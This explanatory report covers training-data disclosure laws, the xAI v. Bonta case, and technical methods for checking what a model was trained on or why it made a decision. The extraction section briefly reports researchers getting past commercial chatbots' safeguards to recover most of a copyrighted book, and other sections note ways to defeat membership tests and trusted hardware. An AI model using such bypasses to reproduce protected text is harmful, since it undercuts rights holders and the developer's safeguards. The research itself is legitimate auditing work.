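If a developer names Common Crawl as a source, a website owner who wants to know whether her page was used for training can look up its address in Common Crawl's public index. But Common Crawl publishes a new version every month or two, and she needs to know which ones the developer used. Finding her page in a version from 2022 would prove only that the developer could have got it there. Even if the developer had named that version, it might have filtered her page out before training, since developers discard much of what they collect.

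The name of the developer's own crawler could be more useful to her. If she runs her own website, she can search its visitor log for that name, and a visit to the page with her portrait would be good evidence that the developer had copied it. She could also block the crawler from then on, but she can't do either if the developer leaves the name out.

A list of domains that followed the template would be of limited help to her. The template requires only the top 10 per cent of the domains a developer crawled, ranked by how much content it took from each, and small companies can list fewer. A developer that crawled five million domains would list 500,000. The list would probably include the website for artists where she posts, but probably not her own small site. Even if she found the artists' website there, she would not know whether the developer took her portrait or only other people's.

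Her search therefore ends with a category such as "public material", or with the name of a huge data set. She can ask the developer about the portrait, but neither law obliges it to answer. The AI Office can demand documents that the public never sees, and it is now investigating whether developers' summaries comply with the Act. The summaries may improve as a result, but even an excellent one would usually give her a good lead rather than proof.

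### xAI v. Bonta

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, thinks California already demands too much. It sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect, and published a short disclosure the next day as a precaution. In January 2026 it asked a federal court for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped California from enforcing the law while the case continued. The company has since become SpaceXAI.

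*Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) contains xAI's arguments. The first relies on the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which requires the government to pay for private property, including trade secrets, that it takes for public use. xAI claims trade secrets in the sources and sizes of its data sets and in its methods of cleaning them. Its lawyers gave the example of a model for legal work. Many developers would train such a model on material from the courts' websites, but a developer that also used a less obvious source, or assembled its own collection of legal briefs, might produce a better model. A competitor that learned of the source could get the same material.

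xAI also argued that the law violates the First Amendment, which protects people against being forced to speak as well as against censorship. And it called the law unconstitutionally vague, because the legislators never defined "data set" or explained how detailed a high-level summary must be. Consumers, in its view, would gain little in return. They want to know how well a model performs, and only competitors have the expertise and the motive to study its data.

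The free-speech argument depends heavily on which test the court applies. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains the three possible tests. Under strict scrutiny, a state must show that its law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive. Intermediate scrutiny, which applies to commercial speech such as advertising, requires the state to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. Most disclosure laws pass a more relaxed test, from a case called *Zauderer*, which lets a state require businesses to publish uncontroversial facts if the requirement is reasonably related to the state's interest and not unduly burdensome.

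Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request for an injunction on 4 March 2026. He accepted that xAI could sue, because it had disclosed little, plainly wanted to disclose no more, and had no assurance from California that this was enough. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he also accepted that data sets could in principle be trade secrets. But xAI had described the industry in general terms and had not alleged that its own sources or cleaning methods were unusual. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him criticizing xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". xAI could not easily be more specific in public without revealing the secrets, although courts let companies file evidence confidentially.

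On free speech, Bernal decided that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help the public compare products. xAI had argued that California really wanted to root out biased data, which would have brought the law closer to regulating opinion. He replied that the phrase about bias came from a supporter of the bill, and that nothing in the law requires developers to assess their data for bias. He found it hard to believe that no consumer could learn anything useful about a model from its training data. However, he applied intermediate scrutiny rather than the relaxed test, because the Supreme Court has used the latter only in cases about misleading advertising. He found it too early to decide whether California demanded more than necessary, and wrote that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", which falls short of the likelihood required for an injunction.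 He also judged the vagueness claim premature, and noted that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. It argued that mere "consumer curiosity" can't justify the law and that Bernal had speculated that California might one day produce a better justification, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). It added in its reply that even a partial account of its sources could tell competitors what to collect.

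California answered that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in informing the public, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The state also argued that summaries help people judge where a system's biases and limitations might come from. That argument could be risky, since Bernal had upheld the law partly because it did not aim at bias.

Several groups filed briefs supporting California. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief asking the court to apply the relaxed test whenever a law promotes accurate information about commercial products. The Knight Institute, which defends free speech, argues that large technology companies control what the public can learn about AI, and that people need the information as citizens as well as consumers. A group of AI researchers warned that undisclosed training data can conceal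 personal information, illegal material and "benchmark contamination", according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026).

Benchmark contamination occurs when questions from a public test get into the training data, so a model can score well because it has already seen the answers. This weakens xAI's suggestion that consumers should look at performance instead of data, because they can't interpret a test score without knowing whether the model had seen the test. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately discloses the overlap between its training data and test questions. A high-level summary under AB 2013 probably wouldn't reveal it either, so the researchers' point supports disclosure in general more than it supports this law.

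The appeals court heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The question is fair, because the law's 12 topics are only a minimum. As of 28 November, the court had not published a decision and the law remained in force. The judges are considering only whether to grant the temporary injunction, so xAI could still win the case if it loses the appeal.

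The law's effect depends on how detailed a summary has to be. California's lawyers argue that it requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified a secret it would have to reveal. If they are right, xAI would have to disclose little, and the illustrator would learn little more than she can now. If the law requires enough detail to help her, xAI's trade secret claim becomes stronger. Bernal's reasoning also favours information that helps customers choose a product, whereas the illustrator may never use Grok and has a different interest in the data.

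In Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, lawyers worry that a broad ruling in favour of strict scrutiny would also endanger California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require the largest developers to publish their plans for managing serious risks. Ben Rashkovich is a lawyer at Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which filed a brief for California with 28 scholars and civil society groups. He expects the state to win, but points out that repeated requests for injunctions could cause disclosure laws to be blocked and reinstated unpredictably. Even intermediate scrutiny would give companies a stronger basis for such requests than the relaxed test.

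Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask companies for facts about their products and to avoid asking for judgements on contested subjects. Requiring a company to disclose where its data came from is safer than requiring it to say whether the data is biased. By this reasoning, a requirement to disclose the kind of fact that would help the illustrator is also among the easier ones to defend in court, provided that legislators can connect that fact to a product.

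### Proposals for itemised lists

Some legislators want developers to account for individual works. AB 412, a California bill that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in 2025, proposed that developers document the copyrighted works they knew they had used and set up a way for owners to ask about their own. Under the bill, the illustrator would have gotten a direct answer to her question if she had registered her drawings.

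The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, argues that developers could not comply with such a rule. Copyright arises automatically, most works carry no reliable record of ownership, and the US Copyright Office has no database against which a developer could match billions of files. The Foundation also fears that the cost would drive out small developers and leave the market to the largest companies, which can afford lawyers and licences.

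This objection is convincing against a list organised by owner, because a developer that collects a picture from a fan's website may have no way to find out who drew it. It is much weaker against a list organised by web address, because a crawler needs a page's address to copy it. LAION, a non-profit, published such a list. The harder problem is that one picture may appear at hundreds of addresses, most of which the artist has never seen.

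A search tool could deal with some of this. A developer can compute a fingerprint of each picture, a short code that stays nearly the same when someone resizes the file, and compare it with the fingerprint of a drawing that the illustrator uploads. If each fingerprint takes up 64 bytes, then five billion pictures need

5,000,000,000 × 64 bytes = 320 gigabytes

which fits on an ordinary laptop. Storage is therefore no obstacle for new models, although the search would miss heavily cropped or altered copies. For older models the developer may no longer have the pictures. Text is more difficult, since a novel may be present in full, in extracts or only in quotations by reviewers, and the law would have to define which of these count.

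Some of the smallest developers the Lab graded produced the most useful summaries, so at least some small companies can afford to document their data in detail. But these developers chose well-documented data from the start, and the EU did not ask them to list individual works. A start-up that builds on someone else's model or data set may have no records to publish, and a strict rule could well keep it out of the market.

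Britain has had a similar argument about "input transparency", meaning information about what goes into a model rather than labels on its output. In 2025 the House of Lords repeatedly amended a data bill to make developers tell copyright owners which works they had used and how they had obtained them. Beeban Kidron, a film director and member of the Lords, led the campaign, arguing that owners can't enforce their rights against copying they can't see. The government had the House of Commons remove the amendments each time. Ministers did not dispute the value of transparency but wanted to settle it together with the wider question of whether developers need permission to train. The bill became law that June, requiring the government to report on the subject but not requiring developers to disclose anything.

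Kidron's argument is strong, but the ministers were right that the questions are connected, because a developer has more to fear from a list of its training data if it needed permission to use that data.

The accuracy of an itemised list also depends on how well the company searches its own records. Law360 reported that the judge looking at one such list doubted that Meta had trained on just nine magazine issues. The publishers could challenge the list because they were already in court and could ask for more evidence. The illustrator would have no comparable way to test a "no match" result from a search tool.

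Will Orr, who studies how researchers build data sets, raises a different objection, that a list of a data set's contents does not show why they were chosen. The people who build a data set decide which websites to crawl, which pictures count as low quality and what to leave out, and those decisions may matter more than any single item. Suppose a developer filters out pictures whose captions contain words it considers offensive, which removes most pictures by and about gay people. A list of the remaining pictures would be complete and accurate, but few readers would notice what was missing or learn why.

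The two laws require developers to say little about the reasons for their data choices. AB 2013 requires them to say how the data serves the system's purpose and whether they cleaned it, which a company can do in a sentence or two. The index goes further and calls for the instructions that companies give to the people they pay to produce data. These instructions are valuable because companies write them for their own use. Outsiders can compare a list of sources with visitor logs and other evidence, but they have little evidence for checking a stated motive.

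Orr's objection matters most to people who want to know why a model treats some groups worse than others or fails in certain languages. It matters less to the illustrator, who wants to know whether the developer copied her portrait. She could find that out from a truthful list or search tool, even if the developer never explained why it wanted the picture.

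## Can claims about training data be checked without taking the developer's word?

The illustrator's search through public documents led only to a category such as "public material". To learn more, she needs evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's word. Some tests require only the finished model, while others require the training data or a developer willing to prepare proofs during training.

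### Testing a finished model

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Training on a text tends to make that text more predictable to the model. A membership inference test looks for this effect by comparing a text with similar texts that the developer can't have used. In the simplest version, the score is an average of logarithms:

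score = [log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ] / n

Here p₁ is the probability that the model gave the first token, p₂ the probability it gave the second after reading the first, and so on. A higher score means a more predictable text. The tester scores many texts that the developer did not use, sets a threshold that only 1 per cent of them pass, and concludes that any other text that passes was used. That 1 per cent is the false-alarm rate, and the share of used texts that pass is the detection rate. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued that researchers should judge tests by their detection rate when false alarms are very rare, and found that most earlier tests did poorly by that measure.

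Many early tests for whether a text was used to train a language model looked more accurate than they were because of how researchers chose the texts. They used older articles as examples of training texts and articles published after the model was trained as examples of unused ones. *SoK* (2024) showed that a program that only counted words, without using the model, could tell such groups apart, mainly by the years they mentioned. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) found that the tests also picked out older Wikipedia articles that had never been in the training data.

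Tests for whether a text was used in training do worse when the comparison is fairer. Researchers often report the chance that a test scores a random used text above a random unused one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tried 18 tests on the OLMo 2 models, whose training data the Allen Institute for AI has published. The best tests averaged only 0.68, although they did much better on collections of mathematics exercises. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) used a test that needs far more computation, because it compares a model with many others trained with and without the text. The researchers trained more than 4,000 models of up to a billion weights, and the test stayed below 0.7 under typical training conditions.

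In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated one stage in the training of the smallest OLMo 2 model, inserting one randomly chosen document from each of 7,814 pairs. Most pairs were matched for source, length and difficulty. They compared the resulting model with the Allen Institute's own run, which used the same data without the insertions. No outsider would have such a good comparison, yet at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the planned test detected only 3.8 per cent of new documents inserted once, and a refined version detected 8.8 per cent.

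Repetition made papers much easier to detect. The planned test detected about 6 per cent of scientific papers inserted once, 41 per cent of those inserted four times and 79 per cent of those inserted eight times, though the last two figures are rough because each comes from about a hundred pairs. A drawing that fans have copied to many websites may similarly be easier to detect than one that appears only on the illustrator's own site. For many image generators, though, she would need a different score, such as how accurately the model can remove noise from her picture.

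### Why most accusations could be false

Suppose a developer trained on 10,000 works out of 1,000,000, and a test detects 20 per cent of those 10,000 with a 1 per cent false alarm rate. That detection rate is more than twice that of the refined test.

| | Used | Not used | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Works the test flags | 2,000 | 9,900 | 11,900 |

The developer trained on only 2,000 of the 11,900 flagged works, or about 17 per cent. False alarms outnumber correct flags because there are far more unused works than used ones. The test also misses 8,000 works that the developer did use.

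The same test is much more informative about a work that is already under suspicion. Suppose the illustrator finds the developer's crawler in her website's visitor log and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the developer used her portrait. If the test flags the portrait, the probability rises to about 95 per cent. If it doesn't, the probability falls only to about 45 per cent, because the test misses most of the works that were used, so a developer can't clear itself with a negative result.

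This calculation assumes a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that outsiders can't verify that rate for a commercial model. Outsiders would have to retrain the model without the disputed work, and they lack the rest of the data and the money. Testing other works doesn't verify the rate either, because the disputed one may be unusually predictable for a reason unrelated to training.

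### Collections and planted marks

A publisher with many books can get stronger evidence by testing them together, because the small effects of training add up while much of the random variation cancels out. Banaei and colleagues needed 13 matched pairs with their near-perfect comparison model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a collection had been used in training, at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. They needed 87 pairs when the comparison was an earlier published version of the model.

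However, the unused works must closely resemble the used ones. Training on the inserted scientific papers also made unused scientific papers more predictable. When the researchers compared 13 unused papers with posts from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer website, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9 per cent of the time, a kind of error that a larger collection doesn't correct.

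Zhang and colleagues argue that unpublished drafts are a flawed comparison for testing whether a model trained on a published book, even though they share its author and subject, because publication changes what other people write. Reviewers quote the book and fans discuss it, so its published passages may be more predictable than the drafts even to a model that never trained on the book.

*Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to limit the share of false accusations in a list of suspected works. In one experiment with a limit of 5 per cent, 4.94 per cent of the accusations were false, compared with 13.11 per cent for an earlier method. This would help with the 11,900 flagged works, although the list might become very short. But the guarantee requires a set of works that are known to be unused and that resemble the unused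 works under suspicion. The paper suggests works made after the model's training or never published, which brings back the problems with dates and drafts.

An owner who plans ahead can avoid the need for comparable works by planting a random mark. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a news publisher adds a random nine-digit number to each article before posting it. Later it checks how predictable the model finds the real number compared with all the other numbers it could have drawn. If the developer never used the article, the real number is no more likely than any other to come near the top of this ranking, so

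false-alarm rate ≤ k / N

where N is the number of possible marks and k is the lowest rank that the publisher will accept as evidence. With a billion possible numbers and k = 1,000, the rate is at most one in a million. The publisher doesn't need to know anything about the rest of the training data. But the mark can't help with articles that the developer has already collected, and a developer might remove it when cleaning the data. The publisher also needs the model's probabilities, which many commercial chatbots don't reveal.

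A developer could defeat many tests by rewriting texts before training on them. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) further trained an existing model on paraphrased documents, and nine tests for detecting the originals became much less effective. They conclude that such tests can't settle a copyright dispute on their own. They also note that the *Bartz* ruling on Anthropic's use of books relied on documents and the company's admissions, not technical analysis of the model.

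### Extracting memorised text

Long passages that a model reproduces are much stronger evidence than slightly raised probabilities. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 200 books on 14 models with published weights. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50, then moved ten characters along and repeated this to the end of the book. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1 per cent. This sounds low, but even a model that gave every correct token a 90 per cent chance would produce all 50 with a probability of only

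0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005

or 0.5 per cent. To check for coincidences, the researchers tested books from 2025 on models that had finished training earlier. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, nothing in them came anywhere near the threshold.

Results varied widely between books. The table shows how much of two books lay in passages that a model would reproduce at least 1 per cent of the time. All three models had trained on Books3, a collection of pirated books that includes both.

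| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

Failure to extract a book from a model is no evidence that the developer left it out of the training data. *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, the first-named author in the lawsuit against Meta, was in the training data, but extraction finds almost no trace of it. A low average can also hide extensive memorisation of individual books. Llama 3.1 70B memorised only about 0.6 per cent of the passages sampled from Books3 but almost all of George Orwell's *1984*.

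Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reproducing books, but these don't always work. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) report experiments they ran on four chatbots in August and September 2025. They got past the safeguards in some of these experiments. They recovered 95.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent from Grok 3 and 4.0 per cent from GPT-4.1. They used different settings for each system, so these figures can't be used to rank the companies. The experiments covered eleven copyrighted books in all, and most of the experiments recovered 10 per cent or less.

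Extraction tests can also overstate how much a model has memorized if they count very short matches. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported that models could reproduce up to 85 to 90 per cent of some books after further training. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that this figure counted matches of only five words, while the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the passages, which could have supplied some of the wording. Cooper accepts that the paper's matches of hundreds of words are genuine, and wrote the critique partly because people considering lawsuits wanted to cite the 85 to 90 per cent figure.

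*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) measures how often a model reproduces short stretches of text it was not trained on. The largest OLMo 2 model reproduced ten-token endings of Wikipedia passages outside its training data about 24 per cent as often as endings of passages inside it. Anyone who claims to have extracted short passages of training data therefore also needs to test comparable passages that were not used in training.

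A long match still doesn't identify which copy a developer used. Cooper and colleagues extracted a passage from a Barack Obama speech from a model that hadn't trained on the book they were testing, presumably because the speech appears on many websites. Images are also hard to extract. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tried to extract the 350,000 most duplicated images in the training data of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and recovered only about a hundred near-copies, so their method would probably not recover the illustrator's portrait.

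### Searching open training data

If a developer publishes its training data, the illustrator can look for her work directly. Few developers do, even among those that publish weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Exceptions outside that group include the Swiss public model Apertus, whose makers released its weights, data and training code. When Shi and colleagues chose a model for their tests, they found only two families with complete data for every stage of training, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3.

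The Allen Institute also built OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), a tool that searches this data for the sources of a model's wording. It uses an index called a suffix array, which lists every position in the training text in the alphabetical order of the words that follow it. Software can find a phrase by checking the middle of the index, discarding the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeating. Even with 4 trillion tokens, this takes only about 42 steps. OLMoTrace finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training data, retrieves the documents that contain them, and ranks these documents with a standard search-engine formula.

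Small changes in wording can defeat this kind of matching. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace worked well on snippets of seven tokens, but did much worse than a rival method on those longer than 15, because each new name interrupted the match.

A match also doesn't prove that the document influenced the answer. Suppose a model answers that Sweden gave publishers a right to see government records in 1766, and OLMoTrace finds the same sentence on a history website. Hundreds of other pages may state the same fact in different words, and the model might have produced the sentence without that website.

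Influence functions address this question by estimating how an output would change if one training document counted for slightly more. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted them from statistics to modern machine learning in 2017. The influence of a training document z on an output q is

I(z, q) = −∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, a number that falls as a text becomes more predictable to the model. ∇L(z) is the gradient, a list of how quickly the loss on the document would change if each weight, taken separately, increased slightly, and ∇L(q) is the same list for the output. The ᵀ means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results. H is a table of how the gradient of the average loss over all training documents changes as the weights change, and its inverse, H⁻¹, converts one document's gradient into the resulting shift in the weights.

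In a model with a single weight, these are ordinary numbers. If ∇L(z) = −3, ∇L(q) = −4 and H = 2, then

I = −(−4) × ½ × (−3) = −6

The negative result means giving the document more weight would lower the loss on the output, making the output more likely. If the document was one of 1,000 equally weighted documents, removing it would raise the loss by about 6/1,000, or 0.006.

For a model with a billion weights, H has a billion rows and a billion columns, so researchers have to approximate it. Roger Grosse and colleagues did so in 2023 for models of up to 52 billion weights. In the larger models, influential documents often shared the output's theme but not its wording, so a search for exact phrases would miss them. The formula also assumes that training continued until small changes to the weights no longer reduced the loss, which is rarely true of large models. And it gives a number for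 any document, including one the developer never used, so it can't replace a record of the training data.

### Committing to data in secret

Even published data leaves some doubt, because a developer could publish one collection and train on another, or leave out the data most likely to get it sued. A cryptographic commitment at least prevents the developer from changing its account later, and lets it keep the data secret. It uses a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short code, often 32 bytes long. Changing one pixel of a picture gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same code.

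Suppose the training data consists of four files, A, B, C and D. The developer computes a code for each file, combines the codes in pairs, and then combines the results:

a = hash(A), b = hash(B), c = hash(C), d = hash(D)

e = hash(a, b), f = hash(c, d)

root = hash(e, f)

The developer publishes only the root, signed and dated. If the illustrator's portrait is file C, it can prove this by sending her d and e. She computes c from her own copy of the portrait, combines it with d to get f, and combines e with f. If the result equals the published root, file C was in the collection. She sees none of the other files. In practice the developer would add a secret random number to each file before hashing it, so that she couldn't identify file D by hashing pictures she already had. For five billion pictures she would need 33 codes, which take up about a kilobyte.

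This structure, called a hash tree, works only for exact copies of files. If the developer shrank her portrait before storing it, her copy would give a different code. The tree also can't show that the developer trained on the files in it, or only on those files. A developer could leave her portrait out of the tree, train on it anyway, and still have a valid root.

### Checking the training itself

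*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposes closing that gap with a tree that also covers the training method and the order in which the model received the data. A verifier with this information can repeat the training and see whether it produces the same weights, but this takes a lot of computing power. Even for a small model, Banaei and colleagues had enough to repeat a stage of 50 billion tokens, but not the 4 trillion tokens of pre-training that came before it.

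Another method, proof of learning, takes less computation. The developer saves the model's weights at regular intervals during training, and the verifier repeats the training for only some of those intervals. Suppose there are 1,000 intervals and the developer used undeclared data in 50 of them. A verifier who repeats 60 at random has about a 95 per cent chance of choosing at least one of the 50. If the only undeclared data is one portrait in one interval, the chance is 6 per cent. Even a verifier who repeats that interval might miss the portrait, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips and the check has to tolerate small differences. Spot checks are therefore much better at exposing a large hidden collection than a single work. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) recommends proof of learning for a public trust that would license data to developers,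 but warns that companies may be reluctant to reveal the saved records because they include the model's weights.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, use the term "proof of training data" for any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier of which data produced a set of weights. In one of their methods, the developer commits in advance to the random numbers that training will use, so that it can't choose them later to fit a false story. Another uses the fact that a model is temporarily better at predicting data it has just trained on. If the model trained on certain documents just before a set of weights was saved, as the developer claims, those weights should predict the documents unusually well. Banaei and colleagues measured how fast this advantage fades. About 68 per cent of it remained after 1,000 to 2,000 further updates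 to the weights, but only 19 per cent after 12,000 to 16,000. Weights saved during training are therefore much better evidence than the finished model. Choi and colleagues' methods caught a wide variety of attempts to cheat, including all the known attacks on proof of learning.

### Zero-knowledge proofs and trusted hardware

All these checks require the developer to show someone its data or weights. A zero-knowledge proof can convince a verifier that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. The developer first publishes a commitment to its weights, which fixes them without disclosing them. It then expresses a calculation with those weights as a list of equations and answers random challenges that it would almost certainly fail if any equation were false.

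Proving every step of training this way still takes too long for large models. Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues reported in 2024 that their system, Kaizen, took about 15 minutes to prove one update of an image classifier with 10 million weights. The OLMo 2 training stage that Banaei and colleagues repeated has 23,852 updates. At Kaizen's speed, proving that many updates would take about 248 days even for the image classifier, which is a hundred times smaller than the OLMo 2 model.

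Newer systems save time by proving less. *ZKPROV* (2025) ties a model to a data set that an authority has signed, without proving each training step. A hospital could use it to check that a model came from approved patient records without seeing the records. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves only how well a finished model does on text that an auditor chooses. Generating a proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, and checking it takes less than half a second. These times cover only the operations the researchers measured, and the largest current models are many times bigger.

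The system could help the owner of a text, even though it doesn't prove how the model got its weights. A simple membership test scores a text by the model's average loss on it, with the sign reversed. A developer could prove that score without revealing the model's weights, so the owner wouldn't have to trust the developer's figure. But the proof would verify only the score, and the test would raise as many false alarms as before.

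Trusted hardware adds far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, so it could suit much larger models. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip uses its secret key to sign a statement of which program ran. If that program hashes each training file as it reads it, the chip could certify that a particular training program, given the files under a particular root, produced a particular set of weights.

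Anyone who relies on a certificate from the training hardware has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the physical security of the machine. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix described an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from protected systems made by Intel and AMD. The attack requires physical access to the computer, which a developer has when it trains in its own data centre. An outsider would therefore have more reason to trust a certificate from a machine the developer doesn't control. The certificate also covers only one training run. It can't show that the starting weights came from clean data, unless an earlier certificate covers them, or that nobody used a forbidden work to write the permitted files.

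### Proof of use and the right to use

Even if the developer proved that it trained on exactly the files in its tree, the illustrator would learn only whether her portrait was one of them, not whether the developer was allowed to use it. In the *Bartz* case, Judge Alsup treated the books that Anthropic had bought and scanned differently from those it had downloaded from pirate libraries. If someone scans a purchased book and uploads the scan to a pirate library, the uploaded copy has the same hash as the original scan, so a receipt would be better evidence than a hash of how the company got its copy.

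A developer could put a licence in the tree next to each picture, but the proof would show only that the document was there. A fan might have uploaded the portrait to a free picture library and ticked a box claiming to own it. The developer's records would be complete and its proof valid, even though the illustrator had never given permission. To find that out, someone would have to ask her, or check who drew the picture and whether she had sold the rights.

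## What explanation can a person get for an automated decision about them?

Someone who is refused a loan needs an explanation of their own case, which no record of training data can provide. They may want to understand the refusal, correct a mistake in their file, or contest the decision as unfair or unlawful. An explanation that serves one of these purposes can be useless for another.

Suppose the bank uses the same two-neuron network as before, written here in one line:

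score = 4 × max(0, 2 × income − 3 × debt) − 5 × max(0, debt − income)

Income and debt are in units of €10,000, and the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 4. According to his file, the applicant earns €20,000 and owes €30,000, which gives him a score of −5. But the file is out of date. He paid off €20,000 of that debt years ago, and with his true debt of €10,000 he would have scored 4 and got the loan.

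### Shapley values

Feature attribution divides responsibility for a result among the model's inputs. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced the best-known method, SHAP. It uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing winnings fairly among players who cooperate. Here the players are the inputs, and the share of input i is

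φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and S is a group of inputs that leaves out i. The sum covers every such group, including the empty one, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. To find v(S), the software scores an imaginary person who has the applicant's values for the inputs in S and a reference customer's values for the rest. The second bracket is the change in the score when input i also switches to the applicant's value. The first bracket weights each change so that the sum is the average change over every order in which the inputs could switch.

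With two inputs, both weights are ½. SHAP normally averages over many reference customers, but one is enough to show the method. Suppose she earns €40,000 and owes €10,000.

| Income | Debt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| €40,000 (hers) | €10,000 (hers) | 20 |
| €20,000 (his) | €10,000 (hers) | 4 |
| €40,000 (hers) | €30,000 (his) | 0 |
| €20,000 (his) | €30,000 (his) | −5 |

income: ½ × [(4 − 20) + (−5 − 0)] = −10.5

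debt: ½ × [(0 − 20) + (−5 − 4)] = −14.5

The shares add up to −25, the difference between her score and his. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods whose shares add up in this way, only this one has certain desirable properties. But the number of scores it requires grows quickly, from four for two inputs to more than a billion for 30, so the software has to estimate the shares. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) points out that SHAP's general method of estimation assumes that the inputs are independent, which income and debt rarely are.

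The applicant learns that his debt counted against him more than his income did. He may then check the debt in his file. If the list included something the bank had no right to consider, he would also have grounds to contest the refusal. But the shares are a poor guide to what he should do next. Repaying €10,000 of his debt would add 5 points, and repaying another €10,000 would add 4. He might expect about 7 points each time if he spread the debt's share evenly over the €20,000 by which his debt exceeds the reference customer's.

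Misreading an explanation can be worse than being given a wrong number. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of heart disease in which older patients had higher SHAP values for age. A doctor would naturally conclude that being older raises the predicted risk, but raising one patient's age while keeping everything else the same lowered his. The effect of age depended on his symptoms. SHAP values match a model's behaviour exactly only if the model is additive, meaning that each input adds or subtracts its own amount regardless of the other inputs.

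### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the applicant's data that would have reversed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed it as a way to help people understand decisions, contest them and get a better result next time. The software looks for altered data x′ that solve

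min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's real data, f is the model and y′ is the score he needs, 4. The first part measures how far the altered application's score is from y′, and d measures how much the software has changed the application. Changing nothing makes d zero but misses the target by 9 points, which is squared, so the first part is 81 × λ. The software raises λ until missing the target adds more to the total than making the change does.

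Wachter and colleagues recommend measuring each change relative to how much that input typically varies between people. Suppose the typical variation is €10,000 for both income and debt. Lowering the debt by €20,000 gives a score of 4 at a distance of 2, while raising the income by €30,000 gives the same score at a distance of 3. Combinations of the two changes have distances between 2 and 3. The smallest change is therefore lowering his debt, and the bank can tell him, "You would have received the loan if you had owed €10,000."

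He does owe €10,000, so he now knows that the file is wrong and that he would have got the loan without the error. The SHAP values could only have made him suspect this.

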